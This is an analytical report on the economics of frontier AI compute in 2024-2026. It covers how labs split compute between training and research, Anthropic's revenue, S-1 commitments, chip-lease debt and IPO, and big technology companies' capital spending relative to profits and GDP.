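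A lab also risks choosing the wrong kind of model, even if the run succeeds. GPT-4.5 accounted for most of OpenAI's spending on final runs in this period, yet o3 scored higher on Anthropic's index of capabilities, as Radar Digital reports. If Epoch AI's assumption about reasoning models is roughly right, the extra training that turned an existing model into o3 cost a small fraction of what GPT-4.5 did. A lab that had put all its compute into a larger GPT-4.5 would have had none left to discover this.

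OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference to serve customers, which supported about $3.7 billion of revenue. Moving those chips to training would have lost the company revenue it needed for the next model. Anthropic has nevertheless set a minimum for research. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* quotes Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, as saying that compute for model development won't go below a certain level "even if it means it's harder to serve customers".

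### A larger run from the same budget

The largest run takes such a small part of a lab's budget that the lab could spend several times as much on it without raising more money. The table shows such increases for OpenAI in 2024, starting from $390 million for GPT-4.5. The last column shows how long each increase would take at Cottier and colleagues' growth rate of 2.4-fold a year.

| What the largest run gets | Cost | Increase | Equivalent growth |
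|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of R&D compute | $1.25 billion | 3.2-fold | 1.3 years |
| Half of R&D compute | $2.5 billion | 6.4-fold | 2.1 years |
| All R&D compute | $5 billion | 13-fold | 2.9 years |
| All compute, including inference | $6.8 billion | 17-fold | 3.3 years |

The bottom two rows are unrealistic because research or sales would stop, and also because OpenAI had a limited number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 384,000 H100s at the end of 2024, after tripling its capacity in a year. If capacity grew steadily, it had about 220,000 in the middle of the year, when it was training GPT-4.5. The 63,000 chips on that run were more than a quarter of that total. Using every chip for the same four months would have made the run only about 3.5 times larger, and any larger run would have had to last longer.

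Epoch AI notes that Anthropic may also be unable to reassign some inference chips to research, even though it pays for them, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft use them to run Claude models for their own cloud customers. Those chips made up roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

A several-fold increase in spending on the largest run still looks possible, and there may be more room for one now than in 2024. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If its largest run took the same share of compute spending as GPT-4.5 did, that run would cost about $2.9 billion, six times the highest public estimate for any run. At Anthropic, the final training compute for most of 2026's models cost less than $205 million each, under 5 percent of what the company spent on R&D compute in six months. Unless outsiders have missed some very expensive runs, the share of compute spending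 that goes to the largest run has fallen.

### If experiments have to grow with the run

The objection to this is that labs need their other R&D spending and can't move it to the largest run. If a run ten times larger needs ten times as much experimentation first, its share of the budget can't rise, and the spending limit applies to the whole budget. GPT-4.5 took about 8 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute. At that share, a lab that could spend at most $50 billion a year on R&D compute could spend at most about $4 billion on its largest run.

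In 2024, OpenAI spent nearly 13 times as much on R&D compute as on training GPT-4.5. That ratio is above Cotra's range of 2 to 10 for the cost of a whole project relative to its training run, but OpenAI's spending also covered work on other models.

Data from the Chinese companies somewhat support the objection. OpenAI spent 35 times as much on R&D compute as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai, yet final runs took a minority of the money at all three. Followers might need far fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders' published work and train on the output of the leaders' models. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs is consistent with that, but Z.ai's share is not. With only three companies and wide error margins, this is only weak evidence that experiments keep pace with the size of the run.

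There is also a technical reason to expect spending on experiments to grow with spending on final runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in training efficiency may come from a handful of changes that help more at larger scale. A lab can't judge such changes properly on a small model, so its tests have to grow with its final runs. But the same article suggests that better data may account for most of the progress in training methods, and improving data may not have to cost ten times as much for a run ten times larger.

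*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 times R&D compute to the power of 0.45. The model gives a rough estimate of what a lab would lose by putting more compute into its final run. If that run's share of R&D compute rose from 10 to 50 percent, the share left for experiments would fall from 90 to 50 percent, and progress would slow to (50 ÷ 90)^0.45, or 77 percent, of its previous speed. Training methods that would otherwise improve 3-fold a year would improve 2.3-fold. The lab would get a run five times larger straight away but fall behind by a factor of about 1.3 each year, so the slower progress would take more than six years to cancel the gain.

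Those numbers imply that labs should do much larger training runs than they do. Their choice of smaller runs suggests that they think experiments are worth more than the formula implies, or that larger models would cost too much to run for customers. The formula also assumes that small experiments are as informative as large ones, and the objection is that they are not.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and finds that halving the growth of compute would halve that growth too. If that's right, a lab with a fixed budget could still pay for one unusually large model by moving money around, but it couldn't keep up its earlier rate of progress that way.

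A lab can also make this move only once. Raising the final run from 10 to 50 percent of R&D compute gives a fivefold increase, while Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Reallocation therefore adds little more than one year of budget growth at that pace. After that, the cost of the largest run can grow only as fast as the budget.

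## Anthropic in 2025 and 2026: how revenue and borrowing raised the limit

How fast a lab's compute budget can grow depends on its sales and on how much money investors and lenders will provide. Anthropic is the best company to study because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Its compute spending has been growing about 4-fold a year, compared with 3-fold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Both rates are above the long-run growth in the cost of the largest training runs.

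### Revenue overtakes the compute bill

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, called an S-1. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November.

Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). It spent $7.3 billion on compute that year, or $1.59 for every dollar of revenue. With staff and other costs included, its operating loss was more than $8 billion, according to Almazora's *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (2026).

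In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $8.9 billion on compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That is $0.55 of compute spending per dollar of revenue, almost two thirds less than in 2025, even though Anthropic spent more on compute in those six months than in all of 2025.

The table breaks this down by quarter. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute as $0.69 for the last quarter of 2025 and $2.08 for the second quarter of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the latest revenue figures, and Epoch AI gives the compute for the third quarter. The other quarterly entries are calculated by subtraction.

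| Period | Revenue | Compute | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | $1.59 |
| October to December 2025 | $2.0 billion | $2.9 billion | $1.45 |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $0.72 |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | nearly $10 billion | just under $0.59 |

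Much of the improvement came from serving customers more profitably. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, up 135 percent from a year earlier, while revenue rose 14-fold. The cost of serving customers therefore fell from about 90 cents per dollar of revenue to 15 cents, which leaves too little to cut for Anthropic to repeat a gain of that size.

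Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, and its compute costs rose relative to revenue. Rijo quotes the company's explanation, which includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations and $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts. This compute cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity on multi-year contracts. If it cost 50 percent more, for example, buying the same compute at long-term prices would have lowered the quarter's compute costs to about $0.49 per dollar of revenue, almost the same as in the second quarter.

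So about half of Anthropic's compute that quarter was capacity it had rented at short notice and at a premium. A company short of money would be unlikely to do that, so Anthropic seems to have been short of chips and willing to give up a quarter's profit to get them sooner.

### Run rates at both companies

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) compares Anthropic and OpenAI by revenue run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Their combined run rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August 2026. OpenAI's run rate had tripled in a year, from $13 billion to over $40 billion. Anthropic's rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026.

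Anthropic's lead is smaller than it looks in these numbers. Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the part it receives, according to a note in Epoch AI's edition of the article.

Anthropic's growth also seems to have slowed soon after July. Its third-quarter revenue annualizes to $68 billion, barely above the run rate reported for the end of July. Unless the July figure came from a few unusually good weeks, sales in August and September can't have been much higher than in July. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the weak quarter to Claude models that users disliked and a strong competing model from OpenAI, and thinks growth probably picked up afterwards.

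Spending plans changed almost as quickly as revenue. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic expected to spend nearly $65 billion between them on training and running models in 2026, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *The great compute crunch* (Kim, 2026). If that total included the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend, Anthropic's share was about $15 billion. By the end of September, Anthropic had already spent nearly $19 billion.

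### How Anthropic got chips it couldn't afford

Anthropic pays for the compute it uses today out of revenue, but borrowing made it possible to order tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips before that revenue arrived. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind that plan. Lenders agreed to much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

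The larger part is $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. The deal works as follows:

1. Anthropic commits to lease the chips for five years.
2. A separate company called AI XPV Platform, which exists only for this deal, borrows the money. The lenders are funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, together with Blackstone and several global banks.
3. The separate company buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic. Lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, with around $24 billion due out by summer 2027.
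4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. If the sale doesn't raise enough, Broadcom makes up the difference for the holders of $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

Broadcom's promise, called a backstop, costs it nothing upfront and lets lenders rely on a company with a long record and many other customers. Keeping the chips, the lease and the debt in a separate company also makes clear what each lender can claim if something goes wrong.

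Under the deal, Anthropic makes yearly lease payments instead of a $34.5 billion purchase. If the payments have to repay all of the debt in five years at an average interest rate of 6 percent, they come to about $8.2 billion a year. That equals nine tenths of Anthropic's annual revenue run rate in December 2025 and one eighth of its run rate at the end of July 2026.

### What the interest rates show

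The lenders hold three kinds of debt. The safest $6 billion pays 1 percentage point more than US government bonds, and another $24 billion pays 5.75 percent. Broadcom's backstop covers both. The remaining $4.5 billion pays 8.5 percent, has no backstop, and is repaid last.

Investors charged the extra 2.75 percentage points for relying on Anthropic and the resale value of its chips. Epoch AI treats this gap as an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's backstop, because part of it compensates investors for being repaid last.

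By a rough calculation, the extra 2.75 points a year would compensate the unprotected lenders for about a 13 percent chance that Anthropic stops paying within five years, if they expected to lose everything in a default. If they expected to recover half, it would compensate them for about a 25 percent chance. Their real estimate was probably lower, since investors also want a reward for taking risks.

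Anthropic could have afforded a higher interest rate. At 8.5 percent instead of 5.75 percent, the $24 billion would have cost it $660 million more a year, less than 2 percent of its compute spending at the third-quarter rate. But the 8.5 percent rate is for a $4.5 billion loan, and nobody has tested whether investors would have lent $34.5 billion on those terms, so the extra $660 million a year may not be the full cost of doing without Broadcom.

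 The backstop may have mattered less for the interest rate than for the amount Anthropic could borrow.

### Google's promise behind the data centres

To house the chips, project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity at five sites. Each project company leases its site to Fluidstack, a data-centre operator, which supplies the capacity to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying rent, Google covers part of the lenders' losses.

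The terms differ from site to site. At Lake Mariner, a 378-megawatt project by the developer TeraWulf, if the tenant misses rent, Google can pay it and take over the lease, or make a payment towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. Even with Google's backing, the project's $3.2 billion of debt pays 7.75 percent interest, 2 percentage points more than most of the chip debt. Google's promise takes effect only when the lease begins, so until then lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings.

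These building loans come to about $10.6 billion per gigawatt, compared with up to $34.5 billion per gigawatt for the chips. The building lenders also have longer to get their money back, because Fluidstack's initial lease at Lake Mariner runs for ten years, while Anthropic's chip lease runs for five.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth at the leading labs. Lenders put up nearly $50 billion for a company with less than $9 billion of annualised revenue, so they should be willing to lend it much more when its revenue is several times as high.

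The evidence is good for deals of this size, but the next ones may have to be far larger. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the chip deal as the start of a platform for more than 20 gigawatts of chips for several labs through 2028. At the price of the first deal, 20 gigawatts would cost up to $690 billion. If Broadcom backed the same share of the debt, it would be backing up to $580 billion, less whatever the labs had repaid by then. Lenders may not believe that one supplier could keep promises that large.

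### From $518 billion to $901 billion of commitments

Anthropic has also signed contracts to pay for computing capacity far into the future. The September draft of its filing put these commitments at $518 billion, according to PYMNTS. The public version of 26 October left the total blank, and people who added up the contracts got different totals. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave the lowest of these totals. Tully counted $630 billion, Kahn counted up to $750 billion including chip leases, and Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion.

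The first amendment put the total at $895.4 billion, and the second raised it to $900.9 billion. The earlier totals probably left out some contracts, so the increase of nearly $400 billion in six weeks did not come entirely from new ones. A single contract gives a cleaner comparison. Rijo reports that the commitment to Google's cloud rose 6 percent in a week, from $114.5 billion in the October filing to $121.3 billion in the first amendment.

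The payments stretch over almost two decades. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030. Anthropic spent about $22 billion on compute in the previous 12 months, so existing contracts alone would roughly triple its spending in one year. The comparison is loose, since a payment and the matching expense can fall in different years. After that, payments under signed contracts grow more slowly, averaging about $117 billion a year through 2030.

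AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) reports that about $213.8 billion, or 24 percent of the total in the first amendment, is in contracts that Anthropic or its suppliers can end or that depend on conditions not yet met. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, for example, is for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*.

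That leaves about $680 billion. The firmest part is the minimum payments to three cloud companies, which Anthropic owes even if it doesn't use the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts Google's minimum at $121.3 billion, Amazon's at $110.0 billion and Microsoft's at $44.9 billion.

### The November share sale

On 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed its share sale. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of that before fees, and existing shareholders received the rest. Seven suppliers bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. The share sale was the largest stock-market debut on record, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq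 trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

*Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. That was above the range the company had set a few days before, but below the $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion that Tully had described as the expected valuation in October. Anthropic raised $117.6 billion by selling about 8 percent of itself. It already had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments by Tully's count, so it ended the year with about $240 billion.

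The new shareholders can't easily force Anthropic to spend less. Under the S-1, a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and an independent trust elects the majority of the board. Shareholders who dislike the spending can sell their shares, which would reduce what Anthropic raises in its next share sale.

### Customers can leave, but the contracts stay

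The main objection to this borrowing is that Anthropic has fixed costs but variable revenue. Kahn reports that about 80 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, while Anthropic's own commitments are more than 80 times as large.

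Revenue is also concentrated among customers whose spending has grown very quickly. Rijo gives Anthropic's net revenue retention as about 900 percent, meaning existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year before. Total revenue grew about 12-fold over the same year, so roughly three quarters of it came from customers Anthropic already had. About 250 of them had each spent more than $10 million in the past year. A customer whose bill has grown ninefold has a strong reason to cut it, and can do so by sending some of the work to a cheaper model.

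Amodei has said that Anthropic plans around a lower-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. Published figures allow a rough test of that plan. Suppose revenue stays at $68 billion a year until the end of 2030, and costs other than compute and the donation charge stay at their third-quarter rate of about $22 billion a year. Over those four and a quarter years, Anthropic would take in $288 billion and owe $452 billion for compute and $94 billion for the other costs. The shortfall of about $257 billion is slightly more than the $240 billion it has, so it would run out of money in about autumn 2030. If revenue halved and stayed there, it would run out by the middle of 2029.

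The commitments are therefore less dangerous in the short run than one would expect from their total. Anthropic could survive several years without growth, and longer if it cancelled the contracts that allow it. But it would have no money for chips beyond those it had already ordered, and it would be trying to raise more when investors had the least reason to provide it.

Falling demand could make a very large training run cheaper for a while, because Anthropic has to pay for much of its capacity whether it uses it or not. If customers left, the chips that had served them would stand idle, and using them for training would add little to Anthropic's costs. The limit on the next run would then be high, but the limit on runs a few years later would fall.

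### When the supplier is also the guarantor

Anthropic also depends on the credit of companies that profit from its growth. Google sells it cloud capacity, guarantees the rent on its data centres, and has now bought more of its shares. Broadcom supplies its chips, backs most of the debt that pays for them, and bought shares in the same sale. If Anthropic got into trouble, both would lose a large customer, have to pay its lenders, and own shares worth much less.

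Amazon's deal is similar. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's computing capacity over a decade, while Amazon invested $5 billion with an option for up to $20 billion more, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Amazon's investment could therefore fund up to a quarter of the minimum purchase. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* also describes a credit facility that becomes available to Anthropic as Amazon delivers the capacity.

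Anthropic's sources of money are less independent than they look. A supplier that became worried about Anthropic might stop backing its debt, buying its shares and extending it credit at about the same time. Demand for Claude is still real, and by 2026 customers were paying Anthropic far more than its suppliers were investing.

### The loop from revenue to compute

Revenue pays for compute, more compute makes better models, and better models bring in more revenue. This cycle, which You and Bye call the compute feedback loop, explains how the limit on spending could rise so much faster than the economy, and why it might stop rising quickly.

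Revenue can cover a larger share of Anthropic's compute spending when it grows faster than that spending. Between an average quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's compute spending rose more than 5-fold and its revenue nearly 15-fold. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, however, compute spending rose almost 80 percent and revenue 47 percent. One quarter is weak evidence of a trend, particularly because Anthropic was paying extra for short-term capacity and a chip that arrives in September may not earn much until later. But if compute spending kept growing faster than revenue for a year or two, Anthropic would again need investors to cover the difference.

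Revenue growth could slow because the latest jump came from a single advance. According to You and Bye, coding agents became good enough for widespread use around the end of 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. ChatGPT similarly helped OpenAI's revenue grow more than tenfold in 2023, before growth fell to threefold in 2024. How long the current surge lasts depends on whether models soon become good enough for other large kinds of work. If revenue kept tripling every year, You and Bye calculate, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, so growth must eventually slow unless AI transforms the economy.

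Competition could break the loop even if models keep improving. If several companies offer models of similar quality, customers get most of the benefit through lower prices. Kahn notes that Anthropic warns investors it may have to cut its prices. If it halved them and use didn't increase, the result would be the case in which the money runs out in 2029.

The supply of chips sets a different kind of limit. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the world's total stock tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's computing power grew about 4-fold. A lab can grow faster than the world's supply only by taking a larger share of it. If Anthropic and OpenAI together use a fifth of all AI compute, and their use grows 4-fold a year while the total grows 2.5- to 3-fold,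 they would need all of it within about three to six years. Well before then, they would have to outbid other buyers for chips, as Anthropic may already have been doing when it paid a premium for short-term capacity. Their spending could still rise quickly, but more of it would go toward higher prices rather than additional compute.

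## The large technology companies: AI investment as a share of profits and GDP

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, and a few much larger companies own most of the data centres that house them. How fast the labs' compute can grow therefore depends partly on how long Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle can keep raising their capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings.

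*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) collects the five companies' capex from their regulatory filings. The total stayed near $150 billion in 2022 and 2023, then rose 51 percent in 2024 and another 69 percent in 2025. The table adds 2026 forecasts and quarterly spending from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), compiled at the end of October. Oracle's forecast comes from Wachter and Wachter. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

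| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83 | 132 | 220 | 79 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 195 to 205 | 51 |
| Microsoft | 44 | 65 | 170 | about 45 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 135 to 145 | 35 |
| Oracle | 7 | 21 | 65 | (not in Fitzgerald's count) |
| Total | 226 | 381 | 785 to 805 | about 210 without Oracle |

On these figures, capex more than doubles in 2026, faster than the 70 percent a year that Epoch AI measured between mid-2023 and early 2026. The figures exaggerate Microsoft's growth because its 2025 figure covers a financial year that ended in June, but the other four companies nearly double their spending, from $316 billion to about $625 billion. In the third quarter, the four companies in Fitzgerald's count spent 84 percent more than a year earlier.

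Some of the increase in spending does not buy more computing. Amazon raised its spending forecast from $200 billion to $220 billion in July, mainly because memory chips had become more expensive, according to *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Amazon's total also includes spending on robots and satellites.

AI investment of about $800 billion is 2.5 percent of US GDP, up from 1.2 percent in 2025, and roughly 0.6 percent of world GDP. Wachter and Wachter put the peak of the late-1990s telecommunications boom at about 1.5 percent of US GDP. A chart in Parekh (2026, *AI*) shows 1.1 percent for the internet and telecoms and 2.2 percent for the railways, so AI investment may already be larger than either relative to the economy.

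The effect on US output is much smaller than these percentages suggest. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the money goes on imports. Including the effect of the stock-market boom brings his estimate to about 0.6 percent.

### Spending more than comes in

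Alphabet's operating profit was $40.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026), and its capex was 1.3 times that amount. Amazon (2026) reported an operating profit of $28.1 billion for the same quarter, and its capex was 2.8 times that amount. The two companies' combined capex was 1.9 times their combined operating profit, up from about 1.2 times a year earlier.

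A company can do this without making a loss, because its accounts spread the cost of an asset over the asset's useful life. Alphabet spreads the cost of servers and network equipment over six years, and data centres over seven to 40. In the third quarter, about 65 percent of its technical investment went on equipment and 35 percent on data centres. If the other companies split their spending the same way, and data centres last 20 years on average, then $800 billion of capex adds about $100 billion a year to costs, before electricity or any return to investors. For comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of $105 billion in August. The technology companies have many other customers, but they need a lot of new revenue just to cover the depreciation from a single year of building at this pace.

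Cash is a more immediate limit than profit. Operating cash flow is the money a company's business brings in before any investment. Epoch AI found that operating cash flow at the five companies was growing 23 percent a year while capex was growing 70 percent. At those rates, capex would overtake operating cash flow in about the third quarter of 2026.

That forecast seems to have been about right. Fitzgerald reports that the combined 12-month free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell from $151 billion to $62 billion in one quarter. Their free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 must therefore have been $88 billion lower than in the same quarter of 2025. It averaged $52 billion a quarter in the year to September 2025, which suggests that in the third quarter of 2026 the four companies together spent roughly $36 billion more than they took in.

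Alphabet and Meta both had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, sooner than their trends implied. Epoch AI had expected capex to overtake cash flow in early 2027 at Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 at Meta. Alphabet's $9.1 billion shortfall came partly from a European fine and from stocking up on chip systems to sell, so its underlying position was somewhat better. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of notes, which more than covered the gap.

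If the five companies had to pay for everything out of operating cash flow, their capex could grow only about 23 percent a year. With price-performance improving by a factor of 1.35 to 1.49 a year, they could add 1.7 to 1.8 times as much new computing capacity each year as the year before. Faster growth would require money from cash reserves, lenders or shareholders.

### How long two labs can outgrow the world

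The labs have grown faster than this because they have been taking a larger share of the world's chips. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You worked out how long that can continue.

He started from the electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres, which the company said was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Given the likely mix of chips, that is equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. Anthropic had the equivalent of perhaps a million or more. Chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, of which around 16 million would have been running if installation takes three months. The two labs therefore had about 17 percent of the computing capacity in operation, and You's own range is 15 to 20 percent. Adding xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta probably still leaves the combined share below half. Much of the remaining capacity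 is used for advertising and recommendation systems, smaller companies' models, and cloud customers' work.

Suppose that the two labs start with 20 percent and grow their compute 4-fold a year while the world's total grows 3-fold. Their share then rises by a third each year:

share after t years = 20 percent × (4 ÷ 3)^t

The share doubles in about 2.4 years and reaches 84 percent after five. If it started from 17 percent instead, it would reach the same levels only about seven months later.

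The world's total may grow more slowly than You's assumption implies, because sales of new computing power have been growing only about 2.5-fold a year (Juniewicz and You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, 2026). This fits the spending data, since 1.7-fold capex growth times 1.49-fold price-performance growth gives about 2.5. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

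The 2.5-fold rate is for new chips, while You's 3-fold rate is for all chips in use. To compare them, suppose that the total tripled in 2025, as Epoch AI estimates, and that the number of new chips (counted in H100 equivalents) then grows 2.5-fold a year. The total would then grow 2.7-fold in 2026 and a little over 2.5-fold a year after that. The table shows the two labs' share if their own compute keeps growing 4-fold.

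| End of year | World total grows 3-fold a year | New capacity grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| 2026 | 27 percent | 30 percent |
| 2027 | 36 percent | 47 percent |
| 2028 | 47 percent | 74 percent |
| 2029 | 63 percent | over 100 percent |
| 2030 | 84 percent | (impossible) |

With the later figure, the labs run out of chips to rent from other companies about two years sooner, in 2029. Their growth would slow before that, because Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and want much of it for themselves. But a competitor may choose to rent out its chips rather than use them, as xAI did when it rented all of its first large data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, to Anthropic.

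Once the labs' share stops rising, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. You writes that 4-fold annual growth would then require capex to more than double every year. Epoch AI's price-performance figures imply that capex would have to grow 2.7-fold (4 ÷ 1.49) to 3.0-fold (4 ÷ 1.35) a year. Even if capex only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of US GDP.

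You concludes that such growth would be possible only if AI made the economy grow dramatically faster. There is little sign of that yet. Furman describes the evidence of productivity gains from AI as "debatable and not large".

Compute would keep growing after that point, because old chips keep working while companies add new ones. If capex stayed flat after 2027, companies retired no chips, and the capacity added each year grew only through a 1.35-fold yearly improvement in price-performance, the world's compute would grow 1.8-fold in 2028 and 1.6-fold in 2029 on the slower path in the table. That would be a large slowdown for a lab used to quadrupling its compute every year.

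### What the companies must expect to earn

Wachter and Wachter use the same capex figures to estimate how much the companies expect to gain from AI. The paper assumes that the companies invest until the last dollar earns just the return that investors require. If so, one can infer the gains they expect from the amount they invest.

The AI sector in the model produces output according to

Y = z^(1−α) × K^α

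where K is the sector's capital, z is its productivity, and α is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital. Companies keep adding capital until the extra output from one more unit equals the required return plus depreciation. Solving for K shows that the best amount of capital is proportional to z. A company that wants twice as much capital must therefore expect productivity to double, provided that the chance of further jumps in productivity stays the same.

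In the paper's model, productivity in the AI sector has to rise by a factor of about 2.7 to explain the investment projected through 2027. Investment rises far more, from $155 billion in 2022 to $1.09 trillion in 2027, because the companies are trying to build the additional capital they need within a few years. Once they have it, output and capital income in the model are also 2.7 times as high. According to the paper, the companies risk bankruptcy if their profits don't grow in line with their spending.

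This one jump adds about 5 percentage points to cumulative US growth by 2030. Wachter and Wachter also consider further jumps of the same size, with a 50 percent chance in each of two years and so a 25 percent chance of both. Across these scenarios, AI makes up between 8 and 39 percent of the economy in 2030. For the most extreme case, the paper's abstract gives 58 percentage points of extra growth, but its introduction gives about 40.

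The method measures companies' expectations, which may be wrong. It also assumes companies invest to maximise their value. A company that builds data centres mainly because it fears losing customers to a rival might accept a lower return, and the calculation would then overstate its expectations.

The 2027 total was another weak point when the paper came out in June, because no company had published a forecast for that year and Wachter and Wachter had to estimate each company's figure. The total has held up well so far. After the October results, Fitzgerald thought the four largest companies alone would likely reach $1 trillion.

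Others doubt that the revenue will appear. *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion of cumulative revenue by the end of the decade to justify their investments. Gartner expects at most $3.6 trillion of AI revenue from businesses and consumers. The companies may be investing anyway because they are too optimistic, or because they expect a breakthrough that Gartner left out of its forecast.

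### Lenders become cautious

Lenders had doubts too, and in October 2026 they began to charge more to lend. The clearest case is CoreWeave, the best known of the smaller cloud companies that rent out AI chips. *市场终于发现，AI最大的瓶颈不是电，不是芯片，而是钱*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that CoreWeave's shares fell more than 15 percent on 14 October. Bonds it had sold in April traded below 80 percent of their face value that day, which pushed their yield above 15 percent. The cost of insuring its debt implied a better than even chance of default within five years.

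CoreWeave had $104 billion of orders still to fill, but it had to pay for chips and buildings long before customers paid to use them. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, said that CoreWeave could no longer borrow even at 9 percent. He added that a company that borrows at 9 percent to earn 5 percent destroys value however large it gets.

*The AI boom is running out of credit* (Blakeley, 2026) reports that yields also rose on the highest-rated data-centre bonds, from below 5 percent at the start of the year to nearly 7 percent in November. A good part of that increase was probably unrelated to AI. Yields on ten-year US government bonds had risen above 5.3 percent by mid-October, as the government borrowed to cover a deficit of almost $2 trillion.

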